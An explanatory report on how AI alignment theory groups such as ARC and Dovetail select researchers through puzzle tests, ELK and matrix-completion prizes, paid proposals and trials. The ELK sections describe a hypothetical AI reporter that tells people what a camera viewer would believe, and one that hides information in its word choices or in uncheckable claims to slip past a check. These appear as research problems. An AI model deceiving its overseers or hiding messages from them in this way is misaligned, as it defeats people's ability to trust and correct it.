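# Proof tests and paid trials in hiring for AI alignment theory

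## What do alignment theorists do, and why are they asked for sample work?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. Alignment theory is the part of the field that relies more on definitions, proofs and conceptual argument than on experiments. Only a few small organisations do it, including the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and Dovetail, a remote-first group that receives money from the Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British public research funder. These organisations choose staff partly by asking candidates for work samples: timed problems to solve at home, open research problems or written proposals, and paid trials that can last three months.

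The case for theory starts from a limit of testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *Learning Theory* that a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely in a different setting. The institute hopes that theory can supply early indicators of such failures, proofs that certain approaches cannot work, and new algorithms. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026), who founded ARC and now runs it, estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He regards ARC's work as a backup for that case. He also grants one of the main counterarguments, that developers could push existing methods much harder than they do now, and that effort might be better spent there.

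### Explaining a neural network

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, and an automatic training process sets the numbers it uses. Nobody can yet tell from those numbers why the network behaves as it does. For example, researchers can measure how often a large language model solves a certain kind of maths problem, but they cannot predict that rate from the model's inner workings.

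The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to make predictions of that sort, above all about catastrophic behaviour too rare for testers to come across. The obvious method is to sample, running the network on many random inputs and counting the bad outcomes. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) uses a simplified case to show how knowledge of a network's structure could do better. Suppose an output is catastrophic only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of all three holding is 10⁻¹⁸, so a tester would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to estimate it by sampling. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately and multiply the results, using about three million runs in all.

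Real networks contain nothing so tidy. ARC expects that a full explanation of one could be as large as the network itself and just as unreadable, so it wants an algorithm to turn the explanation into an estimate. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that for every network design there is an estimator which, given a suitable short explanation of a particular network, is at least as accurate as sampling with the same computing time. ARC's first version of the conjecture was flawed because the estimator could copy the answer from an "explanation" that contained it. ARC fixed this by requiring the estimator to do well, on average, across randomly chosen questions about the network.

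That repair is typical of the work. Much of the effort goes into finding a statement worth proving, and some ideas at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have not reached that point. The estimator must be "mechanistic", a word with no formal definition so far. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) offers the working idea that the estimator must never assume unchecked behaviour resembles behaviour that has been checked. It also acknowledges that nobody has turned another item on the agenda, a method for noticing when a model does well for the wrong reasons, into a well-defined conjecture. Other work has produced solid results. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* shows how to estimate the average output of a simple kind of network without running it, and for wide networks the method beats sampling in theory and in practice. But these networks have random parameters,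 as networks do before training, and the goal is to handle trained ones. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious aims in time.

### Theorems about agents

Agent foundations is the branch of alignment theory that seeks a mathematical account of goal-directed systems. Its researchers want to define terms such as "agent", "goal" and "world model" exactly, because the arguments that advanced AI is dangerous use them loosely. In *Our research agenda*, Dovetail complains that these arguments are so far conceptual and give little precise guidance on how to proceed safely.

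One example of alignment theory is *General agents contain world models* (2025), which proves that any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its surroundings. The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, where the agent can reach any state from any other and the possible results of each action have fixed probabilities. An agent counts as capable if, for every goal in a large family, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is small.

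The proof works by offering the agent a bet. Suppose an observer wants to find out what a robot "knows" about a sticky door it can push. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can turn left first and then have the door open at most k times in the next 100 pushes, or turn right first and then have it open more than k times. The first move commits the robot to one option, and a capable robot has to favour the likelier one. The observer repeats the question with larger values of k until the robot switches from right to left, which happens close to the typical number of openings. If the robot switches at 30, the door opens on about 30 percent of pushes. By asking similar questions about every state and action, the observer can reconstruct the rules of the robot's world from its choices alone, with an error that shrinks as the bets cover more pushes.

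The original proof assumed an agent that never acts at random and sees the whole state of the world. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in the Dovetail paper *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. An agent cannot avoid learning about its environment by randomising its moves, although the reconstruction from a randomising agent is less accurate and the proof then needs δ to be below one half. Cifuentes also showed that a much smaller family of goals is enough. The theorem does not establish whether any real AI system comes close to the required standard on long chains of goals.

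### The working week and the skill it calls for

In its 2023 advertisement *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) said that its researchers work alone most of the time, on a large problem that the team has divided into smaller ones, and check in with a research advisor perhaps twice a week. ARC compares this to academic work in pure mathematics or theoretical computer science. Some of its problems are purely mathematical, some are informal, and many are in between. Everyone also spends a significant part of their time deciding which directions to pursue, often at a weekly group meeting, and ARC wanted new researchers to take part in this from the start. Two years later, in *Researcher (expression of interest)*, ARC added that a typical researcher spends about a quarter of their time collaborating.

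Dovetail involves more conversation, with two to five meetings a week, partly because the research problems can take a long time to explain. Newcomers need about six weeks to learn enough of the concepts to see how they relate to those problems.

These employers explicitly ask for mathematical maturity, meaning the ability to read, write and judge proofs and to learn new mathematics as needed, whatever courses a person took. Dovetail wants people who can start research at the level of graduate mathematics, and says no other knowledge is essential because "no one is an expert in agent foundations". It has met many undergraduates who qualify, all of whom had gone well beyond their degree courses on their own, so a transcript would not show most of what set them apart.

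The job requires more than maturity, though. ARC also takes on fellows through MATS, a ten-week research fellowship in AI safety. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* lists the mathematical background of a strong undergraduate at a leading university separately from the ability to do productive research on problems nobody has yet stated formally. A mentor elsewhere in the MATS theory track, who studies when one learning system should come to trust another, describes fit as roughly philosophical skill times mathematical skill. A good mathematician who lacks philosophical skill might struggle to see which theorems are useful, while someone with only philosophical skill would probably struggle to produce or check a proof.

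### Why the usual evidence runs short

Most employers of researchers start by looking at a candidate's degree in the subject, papers in known journals, and letters from people who can judge the candidate. Employers in alignment theory have much less of this to go on. MATS reports that strong candidates for its theory track have come from mathematics, theoretical computer science, theoretical physics, formal philosophy and economic theory. ARC's researchers include a former set theorist and a statistical physicist. ARC has said in several hiring rounds that it will consider people who have never worked on alignment, so many applicants have no record in the field.

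Such work also has few established outlets. *An alignment journal features and policies*, by the founders of the new Alignment Journal, describes workshops that don't give researchers formal publications to advance their careers, and online forums where expert review is uneven and often missing. The journal has only begun to invite submissions and plans to open to everyone in October 2026. It will be years before employers can learn much about a candidate from papers published there.

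Even experts may disagree about what good work looks like. In *Pre-paradigmatic*, Dovetail accepts the common description of agent foundations as a field without agreed concepts, theories or methods. Results also come slowly. Dovetail finds that big results on its questions seem to take longer than ten weeks, and a good researcher whose approach fails may have little to show after a year or two.

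This would matter less to a large employer, which can absorb a few poor hires. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had three permanent members on its theory team in 2023 and four permanent staff in 2025, and it now lists five full-time researchers. Another hire would enlarge the team by a fifth, take up time that colleagues would otherwise spend on proofs, and have a say in what the group works on next.

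### Three kinds of sample work

A work test is any sample task that an employer sets because it resembles the job. The simplest kind is the take-home test, a set of problems that a candidate solves alone within a time limit, which at ARC has been three hours. It costs the employer little per candidate, and a physicist from a famous department gets the same questions as someone with no degree. Because the questions are already set, candidates have little chance to show skill at choosing or formulating their own.

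An open research problem has no known answer, or none that the candidate can look up. Some employers ask candidates to attempt one, while others ask for a proposal for how they would approach it. After two interviews, Dovetail pays applicants £200 to spend six to ten hours reading, thinking and writing up a project idea. This kind of task is closer to the daily work, which includes formulating problems. It is also harder to mark, because two candidates may submit plans on unrelated subjects and the assessor has to judge how promising each one is.

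A paid trial is a fixed period of paid work, from two days to three months, after which either side may decline to continue. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls the people on its trials visiting researchers and reports that most of its team joined that way. In 2025 Dovetail offered a ten-week fellowship with a possible extension to a year, which serves much the same purpose. A trial shows the employer how the researcher does the real job, including the false starts and conversations, and lets the researcher judge the employer. It takes weeks of a supervisor's attention and keeps the candidate away from other work for weeks.

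These methods seldom replace the older ones entirely. Timaeus, another alignment research group, lists a half-hour screening call, a half-hour technical interview and references in its advertisement *Research Scientist* (2026), and says that good references can notably strengthen an application. An older advertisement, *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda*, required a record of proving non-trivial original theorems. The typical candidate would have a PhD, but the diploma was optional. ARC treats a research record as a partial substitute for a trial. It expected to offer permanent posts directly only to people whose record was easy to assess.

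### What it means for a test to predict

The standard measure of how well a selection method works is its predictive validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later performance. It runs from 0, where scores don't predict performance at all, to 1, where they predict it perfectly. For a theorist, the performance that matters is the results, papers and useful ideas they go on to produce.

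If an employer picks two candidates at random from the pool and hires the one with the higher score, a correlation of 0.3 between scores and research output gives about a 60 percent chance that the hire is the better researcher, against 50 percent for a coin toss. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 67 percent. The formula is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation, and it assumes that scores and output are jointly normal. Research output is probably more lopsided than a bell curve, with a few people producing a great deal, so these figures are only a guide.

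Sixty percent is a modest edge when choosing between two people, but the edge grows with the number of candidates. An employer who hires the top scorer out of ten on a test with a validity of 0.3 can expect someone about 0.46 standard deviations above the pool's average, or near the 68th percentile. Choosing at random would give the 50th percentile on average.

The same arithmetic explains the appeal of using several methods together. Two uncorrelated tests with a validity of 0.3 each have a combined validity of about 0.42, which raises the chance of picking the better of two candidates to 64 percent. If the scores correlate at 0.5, perhaps because both tests reward quick problem-solving, that chance is only 61 percent. Adding a second puzzle test to a first would therefore help less than adding an equally valid exercise that draws on a different skill.

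## What is in a timed take-home test, and what does solving it show?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) relied on interviews and a day of sample work before it began to use a take-home test. In *ARC is hiring!* (December 2021), Christiano and Xu wrote that ARC's two research staff planned to interview applicants for an hour or two at a time, starting in January, and then pay them to do a day-long work sample. By the end of that hiring round in early 2022, ARC's own copy of *ARC is hiring!* described a simpler process of one two-hour remote interview followed by a full day on site. ARC did not say whether the day on site was the same as the earlier work sample.

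In its 2023 hiring round, the Alignment Research Center listed three stages: a three-hour take-home test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, a 30-minute non-technical phone call, and a one-day onsite interview. It aimed to give a final decision within six weeks of an application and to pay candidates for their time where it could.

ARC gave no reason for the change, but two seem likely. The first is that interviews take a lot of staff time. Two-hour interviews with 50 applicants would take 100 hours, and ARC had a tiny staff and had told people to feel free to apply even if they were unsure. A take-home test takes staff time for each candidate only when someone marks it. The second is that the research had changed. In 2021 ARC mainly wanted people who enjoyed proposing algorithms and finding counterexamples, which is easy to try out in conversation. By 2023 it was running into concrete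 problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and it said it needed people with a strong theoretical background more than before.

It is unclear whether the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still uses the test. An ARC job posting that was online in October 2025 listed the same three stages for theorists and said that a separate process for machine learning researchers would probably have a similar format, but hiring had been on hold since April. ARC's current hiring page describes no test or interviews. It mostly advertises temporary posts for visiting researchers and doesn't explain how ARC chooses among applicants, who may still be sent a test. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), an account by a physicist who spent two weeks there, does not mention a test either. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano promised another hiring round for researchers within months, but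 didn't say how ARC would select them.

### Easier than an olympiad

In 2023 a prospective applicant asked ARC whether the test was meant for olympiad-level theorists or for people who could handle graduate-level work. Mathematical olympiads are competitions for school students, with problems that need a lot of ingenuity but little advanced knowledge. ARC's staff replied that the test questions varied in difficulty, were generally easier than olympiad problems, and should be accessible to graduates with a relevant background. They warned that the difficulty might change in later versions.

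ARC's staff also said that ARC was ultimately interested in research ability, not in whether someone could solve self-contained problems within a time limit. Besides the test, ARC looked at other signals such as a candidate's research record. The staff admitted that research ability is very hard to assess.

A test of that difficulty is probably better at ruling people out than at ranking the best applicants. If most applicants with a strong degree can solve most of the puzzles, their scores will bunch together near the top. A gap of a few marks could then come from a slip, or from one applicant having seen a puzzle before. A low score is more informative, although a good researcher who hasn't done this kind of mathematics for years might get one too. The test is therefore a reasonable first stage, as long as ARC uses the later stages to choose among the people who pass.

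### A sample problem

ARC's advertisements contain no sample questions. The following problem is an illustration and does not come from ARC.

Draw six points and join every pair with a line, which makes 15 lines and 20 triangles. Colour each line red or blue in any way. Show that at least two of the triangles have all three sides the same colour.

Many applicants will know an easier version, in which they only have to find one such triangle. Five lines leave any given point, so at least three of them share a colour, say red. Three of these red lines lead to three other points. If any line between two of those points is red, it completes a red triangle. If none is, the three points form a blue triangle.

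This argument produces one triangle and then stalls, because the second could be anywhere. A different approach is to count angles:

1. Call any two lines that meet at a point an angle, and call the angle mixed if one line is red and the other is blue. If r of the five lines at a point are red, the point has r × (5 − r) mixed angles. That is at most 2 × 3 = 6.
2. There are six points, so the whole drawing has at most 36 mixed angles.
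3. A triangle with both colours has two sides of one colour and one side of the other, so exactly two of its three angles are mixed. No angle belongs to more than one triangle. The drawing therefore has at most 36 ÷ 2 = 18 triangles with both colours.
4. There are 20 triangles, so at least two have a single colour.

More than two single-coloured triangles can't be guaranteed. If we split the points into two groups of three, and colour the lines within each group red and the lines between the groups blue, the two groups form the only single-coloured triangles.

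### What a solution shows

A candidate who solves this without help has noticed that the familiar argument does not give a second triangle, abandoned it, and found something better to count. That last step is most of the difficulty, and nothing in the question mentions angles. Once someone suggests counting mixed angles, the rest is a few lines of arithmetic. Employers can no longer assume that a candidate worked without help, though, because AI systems now write proofs.

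The solution also shows how careful the candidate is. Step 3 depends on two small facts, that a triangle with both colours always has exactly two mixed angles and that triangles never share an angle. Someone who writes "so there are at most 18" without stating either fact may have seen why it is true or may have guessed. A marker can usually learn a lot from which steps a candidate thought worth explaining.

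Clear writing also matters in the job. MATS now lists good communication about technical topics as essential for ARC's fellows. A written proof is a fair sample of part of this skill, but it doesn't show whether the candidate can follow a colleague's half-finished idea or explain their own out loud. ARC would have to learn that from the onsite day.

The value of speed is more debatable, because it probably matters less in the job than it does in a test with a three-hour limit. A researcher who has months for a problem does not need to solve it in 40 minutes, and a strict time limit will penalise some people who think slowly and well. Speed still has some bearing on the job, since much of ARC's early work consisted of thinking up many algorithms and discarding nearly all of them. In answers published with *ARC is hiring*, ARC said that it could almost always rule out an algorithm without running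 an experiment, by finding a plausible situation in which the algorithm would fail. Someone who can see within an hour that an idea is hopeless will get through more ideas in a month than someone who takes a week.

There is also some evidence that puzzles of this type resemble ARC's daily work more than its abstract reputation would suggest. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a physicist's account of a visit, calls the problems "astonishingly concrete" and describes days spent arguing at a whiteboard over some challenging combinatorics problem. The six-point question is also a combinatorics problem. But the visit lasted two weeks, and ARC's staff had picked small projects that suited the visitor's background in statistical physics. Someone else had already turned ARC's aims into problems that a newcomer could start on.

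### The same question about four points

A small change to the six-point problem turns it into research. The first question is how well a careful colouring does compared with a random one.

If a coin toss decides the colour of each line, any given triangle has a single colour with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4, so on average 5 of the 20 triangles do. A careful colouring can reduce this to 2.

This advantage shrinks towards zero as the number of points grows. With 20 points, the same counting argument shows that at least 240 of the 1,140 triangles, or 21 percent, have a single colour. With 100 points, it is at least 39,200 of 161,700, or 24 percent. The smallest possible share rises towards 25 percent, the average share when colours are chosen by coin toss.

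The next question is whether the same is true of larger groups. Four points have six lines between them, and they form a one-colour foursome if all six lines are the same colour. Under random colouring this happens with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32. Can any colouring of a very large number of points produce a smaller fraction of one-colour foursomes?

The mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured in 1962 that no colouring could do better than a random one for groups of four or more. There were good reasons to agree with him, since the claim is true for triangles and the obvious rival colouring does badly for groups of four. That colouring splits the points into two equal halves, with red lines inside each half and blue lines between them. It is as good as any colouring for triangles, but one foursome in eight lies entirely inside one half and is therefore all red. A random colouring produces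 single-coloured foursomes at a quarter of that rate.

But in 1989 Andrew Thomason refuted Erdős's conjecture by constructing colourings in which only about one foursome in 33 has a single colour, slightly fewer than one in 32. Decades later, mathematicians were still trying to close the gap between the best known colouring and the best proven limit.

A candidate can't reuse the angle argument here. The number of one-colour triangles depends only on how many red and blue lines meet at each point, but that information doesn't determine the number of one-colour foursomes. For example, eight points with three red lines and four blue lines at each can be drawn in different ways. One drawing splits the points into two groups of four, with red lines inside the groups and blue lines between them, which gives two one-colour foursomes. Another places the points in a ring and joins each point by red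 lines to its two neighbours and the point directly opposite, with every other line blue. This drawing has no one-colour foursomes. Both drawings have exactly eight one-colour triangles, the number the angle argument gives.

Small cases would also mislead the candidate. Trying six points suggests that careful colouring beats chance by a wide margin, but for triangles this is false in the limit. A sensible person would then expect careful colouring to have no advantage in the limit for groups of four either, but there it does beat chance.

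### What three hours leaves out

A candidate who reads "show that at least two" already knows that the claim is true, that it has a proof, and that the employer thinks someone can find the proof within the time limit. A researcher who wondered about groups of four in 1970 knew none of this. They could have spent years trying to prove Erdős's conjecture and failed however skilled they were, because it was false.

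The most obvious skill a puzzle test leaves out is choosing the question, since the employer does that. Many questions about coloured lines are unanswered, and nearly all of them are worthless to ARC. Experienced researchers can disagree about which questions matter. One reader of the 2023 advertisement objected that they were not convinced it would be useful to answer the open problems in the paper ARC was then promoting. ARC called this a reasonable view and accepted that its writing up to then had not given a complete picture.

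The test also omits the work of making a vague idea exact, since the six-point problem comes with every term defined. ARC's research in 2021 centred on how to get an AI system to report what it knows. Suppose a system predicts what a bank's security camera will show, and a burglar tampers with the camera. The system may correctly predict a peaceful picture even though something inside it reflects the burglary. ARC wanted a training method that would make the system report the burglary. But before anyone can prove a theorem about this, they have to define what it means for a neural network to "know" something, and a poor definition would make the theorem useless.

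Doing productive research without a formal problem statement is a large part of the job. An earlier version of the MATS page on ARC's fellowship listed this ability as essential, while a later version lists it as only preferred. ARC may now have more problems ready to give to a newcomer, or it may have found too few applicants who could show this ability in advance. Either way, ARC still wants it, and a set of well-defined puzzles will not reveal it.

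Self-contained problems are also unusual at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In the 2023 advertisement, ARC pointed to some purely mathematical questions about filling in the missing entries of a matrix, but cautioned that they were unusually difficult, self-contained and well-posed, which it thought made them more suitable for prizes.

A three-hour test also can't show how someone will work after three months without progress, or whether they know when to stop. A candidate who gives up the familiar argument in the six-point problem has lost perhaps 20 minutes. It is much harder to abandon a conjecture after a year's work, especially one that colleagues believe. ARC had to do a version of this when it found a loophole in its central conjecture about explaining neural networks and had to restate it.

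Finally, because anyone can attempt the puzzles with school mathematics, a puzzle test is little evidence of how well someone learns. When another applicant asked in 2023 what use ARC had for physicists, ARC's staff answered that probability theory, computational complexity and discrete mathematics often come up in the research, but that people needed only to be able to pick things up from those areas as required. Employers in this field count that ability as part of mathematical maturity.

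Some of these gaps come from the usual style of question, not the time limit. An employer could write "prove or disprove" instead of "show that", and include a plausible but false statement. It could give candidates a page of unfamiliar definitions and ask them to prove something simple about them. It could describe the burglar and the camera in plain English and ask for two possible definitions of "know", with an objection to each. All of this would fit into three hours, although the last task would be much harder to mark fairly. No three-hour test could show whether a candidate is persistent or can choose a long-term direction.

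### How marking changes the result

ARC has not described how it marks its test, and this matters more than it might seem. Suppose three candidates attempt the six-point problem, and none of them finds the angle proof:

- Ana correctly shows that there are at most 36 mixed angles. She then runs out of time before connecting them to triangles.
- Ben proves that there is at least one triangle with a single colour. He says plainly that this falls short of what the question asked, explains why his method cannot produce a second triangle, and gives a colouring with exactly two.
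- Chen notices that 15 lines allow only 2¹⁵ = 32,768 colourings. He writes a short program that checks them all, and hands in the code with the result.

If the employer gives marks only for a complete and correct answer, Chen gets full marks and the others get nothing. His answer is a valid proof, provided the code is right. It also shows good practical sense, which matters somewhat on a test that includes computer science. But it doesn't explain why the result is true, and the method is infeasible for 100 points.

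If the employer awards marks for each step of the angle proof, Ana comes first. Ben gets no marks because none of his steps are on the list. Chen gets none either, unless the scheme gives full credit for any other valid proof. If the employer instead rewards an honest account of what the candidate has and hasn't established, and examples that test the claim, Ben probably comes first. Who comes first depends on the marking scheme, even when the questions and answers are the same.

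Ben's answer arguably looks the most like research. He understands why his method fails, he knows how much he has proved, and he has checked that nobody could improve on the number two. ARC's staff said they were "ultimately interested in research ability". An employer with that aim would want to see these qualities, and would miss them by marking answers only right or wrong.

Partial credit also helps with hard questions in general. If only one candidate in ten can finish a problem, all-or-nothing marking gives the other nine the same score of zero. Marks for partial progress separate them, and let the employer set questions that even strong candidates won't finish. However, a candidate can collect marks by writing down many plausible first steps without completing an argument. Most olympiad markers guard against this by giving most of the marks for complete solutions and few for unfinished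 ones.

A written marking scheme, agreed before anyone reads the answers, also makes scores more consistent. Without one, a candidate's score depends partly on who marks it and how good the previous answer was. This noise weakens any link between scores and later performance. If two markers' scores for the same answers have a correlation of c, and their disagreements are random, then the test's predictive validity is its noise-free value multiplied by √c. For example, if a test would have a validity of 0.4 with perfect marking, a correlation of 0.6 between markers reduces it to 0.31. If a good scheme raises the correlation to 0.9, the validity rises to 0.38.

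The gain is modest but worth an hour or two of preparation. By the formula for choosing between two random candidates, it raises the chance of picking the better researcher from about 60 to about 62 percent. A marking scheme can also do harm if its author thought of only one solution, because markers who follow it strictly will then agree on the wrong mark, as they would by all giving Ben zero.

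## What do open research problems and project proposals add?

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) pointed potential applicants to its report on Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. They could try out the work before applying and see whether they enjoyed inventing algorithms and counterexamples like those in the report. ARC was glad to hear from people whose own ideas for ELK had failed. It had no solution of its own to compare proposals with.

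### One round of the ELK game

ARC treats work on ELK as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train an AI system, and the breaker describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which the training would go wrong.

In ARC's version of the burglar and the camera, a diamond sits in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers can train the reporter on cases where people know the answer, but two different reporters would pass that training. One answers from the information in the predictor's internal state, while the other gives the answer a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when a thief fools the camera, and the builder has to find a training method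 that favours the first, honest reporter.

A round based on one of the contest entries could go like this:

1. The builder imagines a thief who puts a screen showing a fake picture in front of the camera. The thief tries again and again, each time twice as fast, until the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The honest reporter says every time that the diamond is gone. The other reporter says so only while a viewer could see the screen going up, then abruptly switches to "still there".
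2. The builder therefore proposes to penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the world has changed only slightly. To measure how much the world has changed, the builder compares the predictor's internal states.
3. The breaker replies that the predictor might store its picture of the world as a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes the list but reverses its meaning. The honest reporter's answers would then jump too, and the penalty would fall on it.
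4. The builder suggests making the predictor use a smoother representation. The breaker points out that a tiny change in a ball's momentum can put it in a completely different place a few seconds later, for example if it only just clears a wall.

ARC found no version of the idea that survives these objections. But Sam Marks, the only winner ARC lists under this idea, received $20,000, the largest award in the contest.

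The round requires several skills that a puzzle with a known answer doesn't. The builder has to notice a difference between honest and dishonest behaviour, turn it into a procedure, and decide what "changed only slightly" should mean. The breaker has to invent a situation that defeats the whole approach, not just one careless wording of it.

### The 2022 prize

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 per winning idea. An entry had to handle every counterexample ARC had already listed, so that ARC would need a new one to defeat it, but it didn't have to solve ELK. The top prize was for a promising idea that ARC had not considered, or one that took a new insight to break. ARC also offered to answer questions and comment on rough outlines, because it wanted people to learn how ARC worked through the contest.

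ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals. ARC awarded prizes to 32 of them and honourable mentions of $1,000 each to another 24, for a total of $274,000. Most proposals explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC was surprised by how similar they were to one another. *ELK prize results* lists 16 people or teams under a single idea.

At least one winner later joined ARC. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists Jacob Hilton as winning $10,000 for his own proposal and a share of a $5,000 prize for another. By the summer of 2023 he had a permanent post on ARC's theory team, and he is now ARC's executive director. ARC has published nothing that connects the prize to the job. According to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*, he also had a doctorate in set theory and had done research at OpenAI, so ARC had other good reasons to hire him. Estimating the contest's predictive validity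 would require comparing what winners and losers went on to do, and no such comparison is public.

### Filling in a table

In 2023, ARC's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for an answer to either of two purely mathematical questions about filling in a partly empty table of numbers. The completed table has to be positive semidefinite, a condition every table of correlations satisfies.

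A small example, not from ARC, shows how this can fail. Suppose the correlations between W and X, X and Y, and Y and Z are all 0.9, and the correlation between Z and W is −0.9. The table does not give the correlation between W and Y. Both are strongly correlated with X, so their correlation must be at least 0.62. But Y also has a strong positive correlation with Z, and W has a strong negative one, so the correlation between W and Y must be at most −0.62. No number satisfies both conditions, so nobody can complete the table.

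ARC first asked for a fast way to tell whether a completion exists. For a table with n rows and m known entries, including the whole diagonal, the method should take about n × m steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 rows and 100,000 known entries, that is a billion steps. Textbook methods take about n³ steps, or a trillion, even to check a full table. In the second problem, the solver is given a matrix A and some of the entries of A multiplied by its own transpose, and must find any positive semidefinite table that agrees with those entries, again in about n × m steps. The full product is one such table, but computing all of it takes too long. ARC would also pay for a proof, based on a hardness assumption from the literature, that no such method exists.

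Nobody fully answered either question. ARC's *Matrix completion prize results* lists three awards of $500 for partial progress. ARC concluded that it had probably not overlooked a simple solution, and it lowered its expectations for the estimators that had motivated the questions.

ARC had good reason to think such problems suit a prize. A stranger can start work after reading half a page, and ARC expected a correct solution to be about as easy to check as a paper at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. ARC also needs only one person to succeed, however many fail. Using problems this hard in an interview would be a serious mistake, because nearly every candidate would fail, including the excellent ones, and the interviewer couldn't tell which attempt came closest, since ARC itself didn't know the answer.

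ALTER, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, also tried to recruit with a prize that was about as demanding. It offered $50,000 for a substantial contribution to a mathematical theory of learning agents. The organiser mainly wanted to find researchers to hire, particularly ones who could work with little guidance. Entrants had over a year to produce a difficult new theorem or an unexpected definition with natural properties, and needed at least 12 out of 16 points from the judges to win. ALTER received one submission and judged it insufficient. ARC's ELK contest attracted far more people, probably because entrants could win without solving the problem and could get comments on a rough idea first.

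### Dovetail's paid proposal

Dovetail lets candidates help choose the question. Its 2026 procedure begins with a 20-minute conversation. In a second, hour-long interview, the candidate and Dovetail's researchers discuss their interests and come up with possible projects. The candidate then develops a project into the £200 written proposal, which Dovetail reads before deciding whether to offer a ten-week post.

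The payment works out to between £20 and £33 an hour for six to ten hours of work, close to the £30 an hour that Dovetail pays its fellows. The first version of the procedure, in *Work with me on agent foundations*, offered $200 for four to eight hours.

One project suggested in that version was to work out when two standard ways of describing an agent's goals are compatible. A utility function can score a whole history of events, while a reward function scores each step, and those scores are added up.

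A weak proposal might promise to survey the literature and look for connections. A stronger one might already contain a small result, such as the following, which is an illustration and not a real application. A robot spends two turns in a house with a kitchen and a bedroom, and its owner wants it to visit both. Suppose the reward depends only on which room the robot is in:

- Kitchen then bedroom must earn more than kitchen twice, so the bedroom has to pay more than the kitchen.
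- Bedroom then kitchen must earn more than bedroom twice, so the kitchen has to pay more than the bedroom.

No reward can do both, but a reward that also depends on which rooms the robot has already visited can. The candidate could then propose to find out how much memory other goals require. The proposal would take a few hours to write, and a reader could see from it that the candidate understands the question and that there is something to do next.

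This closely resembles the job, since Dovetail describes many of its ideas as "pre-mathematical" and has to translate them into mathematics before it can prove anything. However, a good plan does not show that its author can carry it out, and it may owe a lot to the interviewer, who helped think of the project. Candidates also write their proposals before they know the field. *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* says that an earlier group of fellows spent most of their first months getting up to speed. Dovetail can therefore learn more from how a candidate handles unfamiliar material than from whether the project is good.

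### What MATS asks of theorists

The theory track at MATS looks for evidence that applicants can do hard formal work, ideally in writing that its mentors can read. A thesis chapter or a careful set of notes could show months of sustained thought, which a ten-hour exercise can't. But a reader can't easily tell how long the work took or how much a supervisor contributed.

Applicants to MATS first fill in a general application, then apply to particular mentors and complete an evaluation for their track. Those who pass a central review may face further evaluations, depending on the mentor, before final interviews. MATS does not say publicly what the theory evaluations contain. Mentors look for such different things that a shared test could cover only some of them. One asks for tools from statistical physics or nonlinear dynamics. Another requires no particular qualifications and looks for "very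 clear and curious thinking", however the applicant shows it. A third studies the moral status of AI systems and wants people who already have ideas about it.

MATS's *Agent Foundations*, an older page for a group under the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, told applicants to submit answers to a set of mathematical problems, which it linked to but did not describe. Kosoy also wanted people who had proved difficult original theorems, turned vague ideas into rigorous ones, and used the literature to fill gaps in their knowledge. Such experience is hard to show in a problem set, so a mentor would have to look for it in an applicant's earlier work.

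### How they compare with timed problems

The costs to the candidate vary widely:

| Task | Candidate's time | Payment | Who chooses the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's take-home test | 3 hours | Where possible | ARC |
| ELK contest entry | Often 20 to 30 hours for a newcomer | A prize for about one entry in six | ARC, but the entrant chooses the approach |
| Matrix completion prize | Up to three months | $5,000 for a full answer | ARC |
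| Dovetail's proposal | 6 to 10 hours, after 80 minutes of interviews | £200 | Candidate and interviewer together |
| Existing writing for MATS | Little, if it already exists | None | Candidate, usually |

An unpaid contest isn't worth the time for most people who enter it to get a job. A candidate with children or a demanding job may have three hours to spare but not thirty. Dovetail's payment helps, and fewer people spend time on a proposal because Dovetail asks for one only after two interviews.

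The main advantage of timed problems is that markers tend to agree. In the ELK contest, ARC had a fairly definite test for each entry, which was whether a known counterexample defeated it. ARC still admitted making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

Sixteen people or teams shared one idea, and ARC had to make fine distinctions between their entries. They proposed to reward the reporter for giving answers that are useful to a second AI system. The simplest objection is that the reporter could encode hidden information in its choice of words. ARC thought this loophole was always available, so entries that left it open got at most an honourable mention. Other entries closed it, for instance by allowing only a small set of possible answers. To find a flaw in those, ARC had to suppose that the reporter could hide its code in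 claims nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC counted that as a new assumption and awarded prizes of at least $5,000, though another careful judge could have drawn the line elsewhere.

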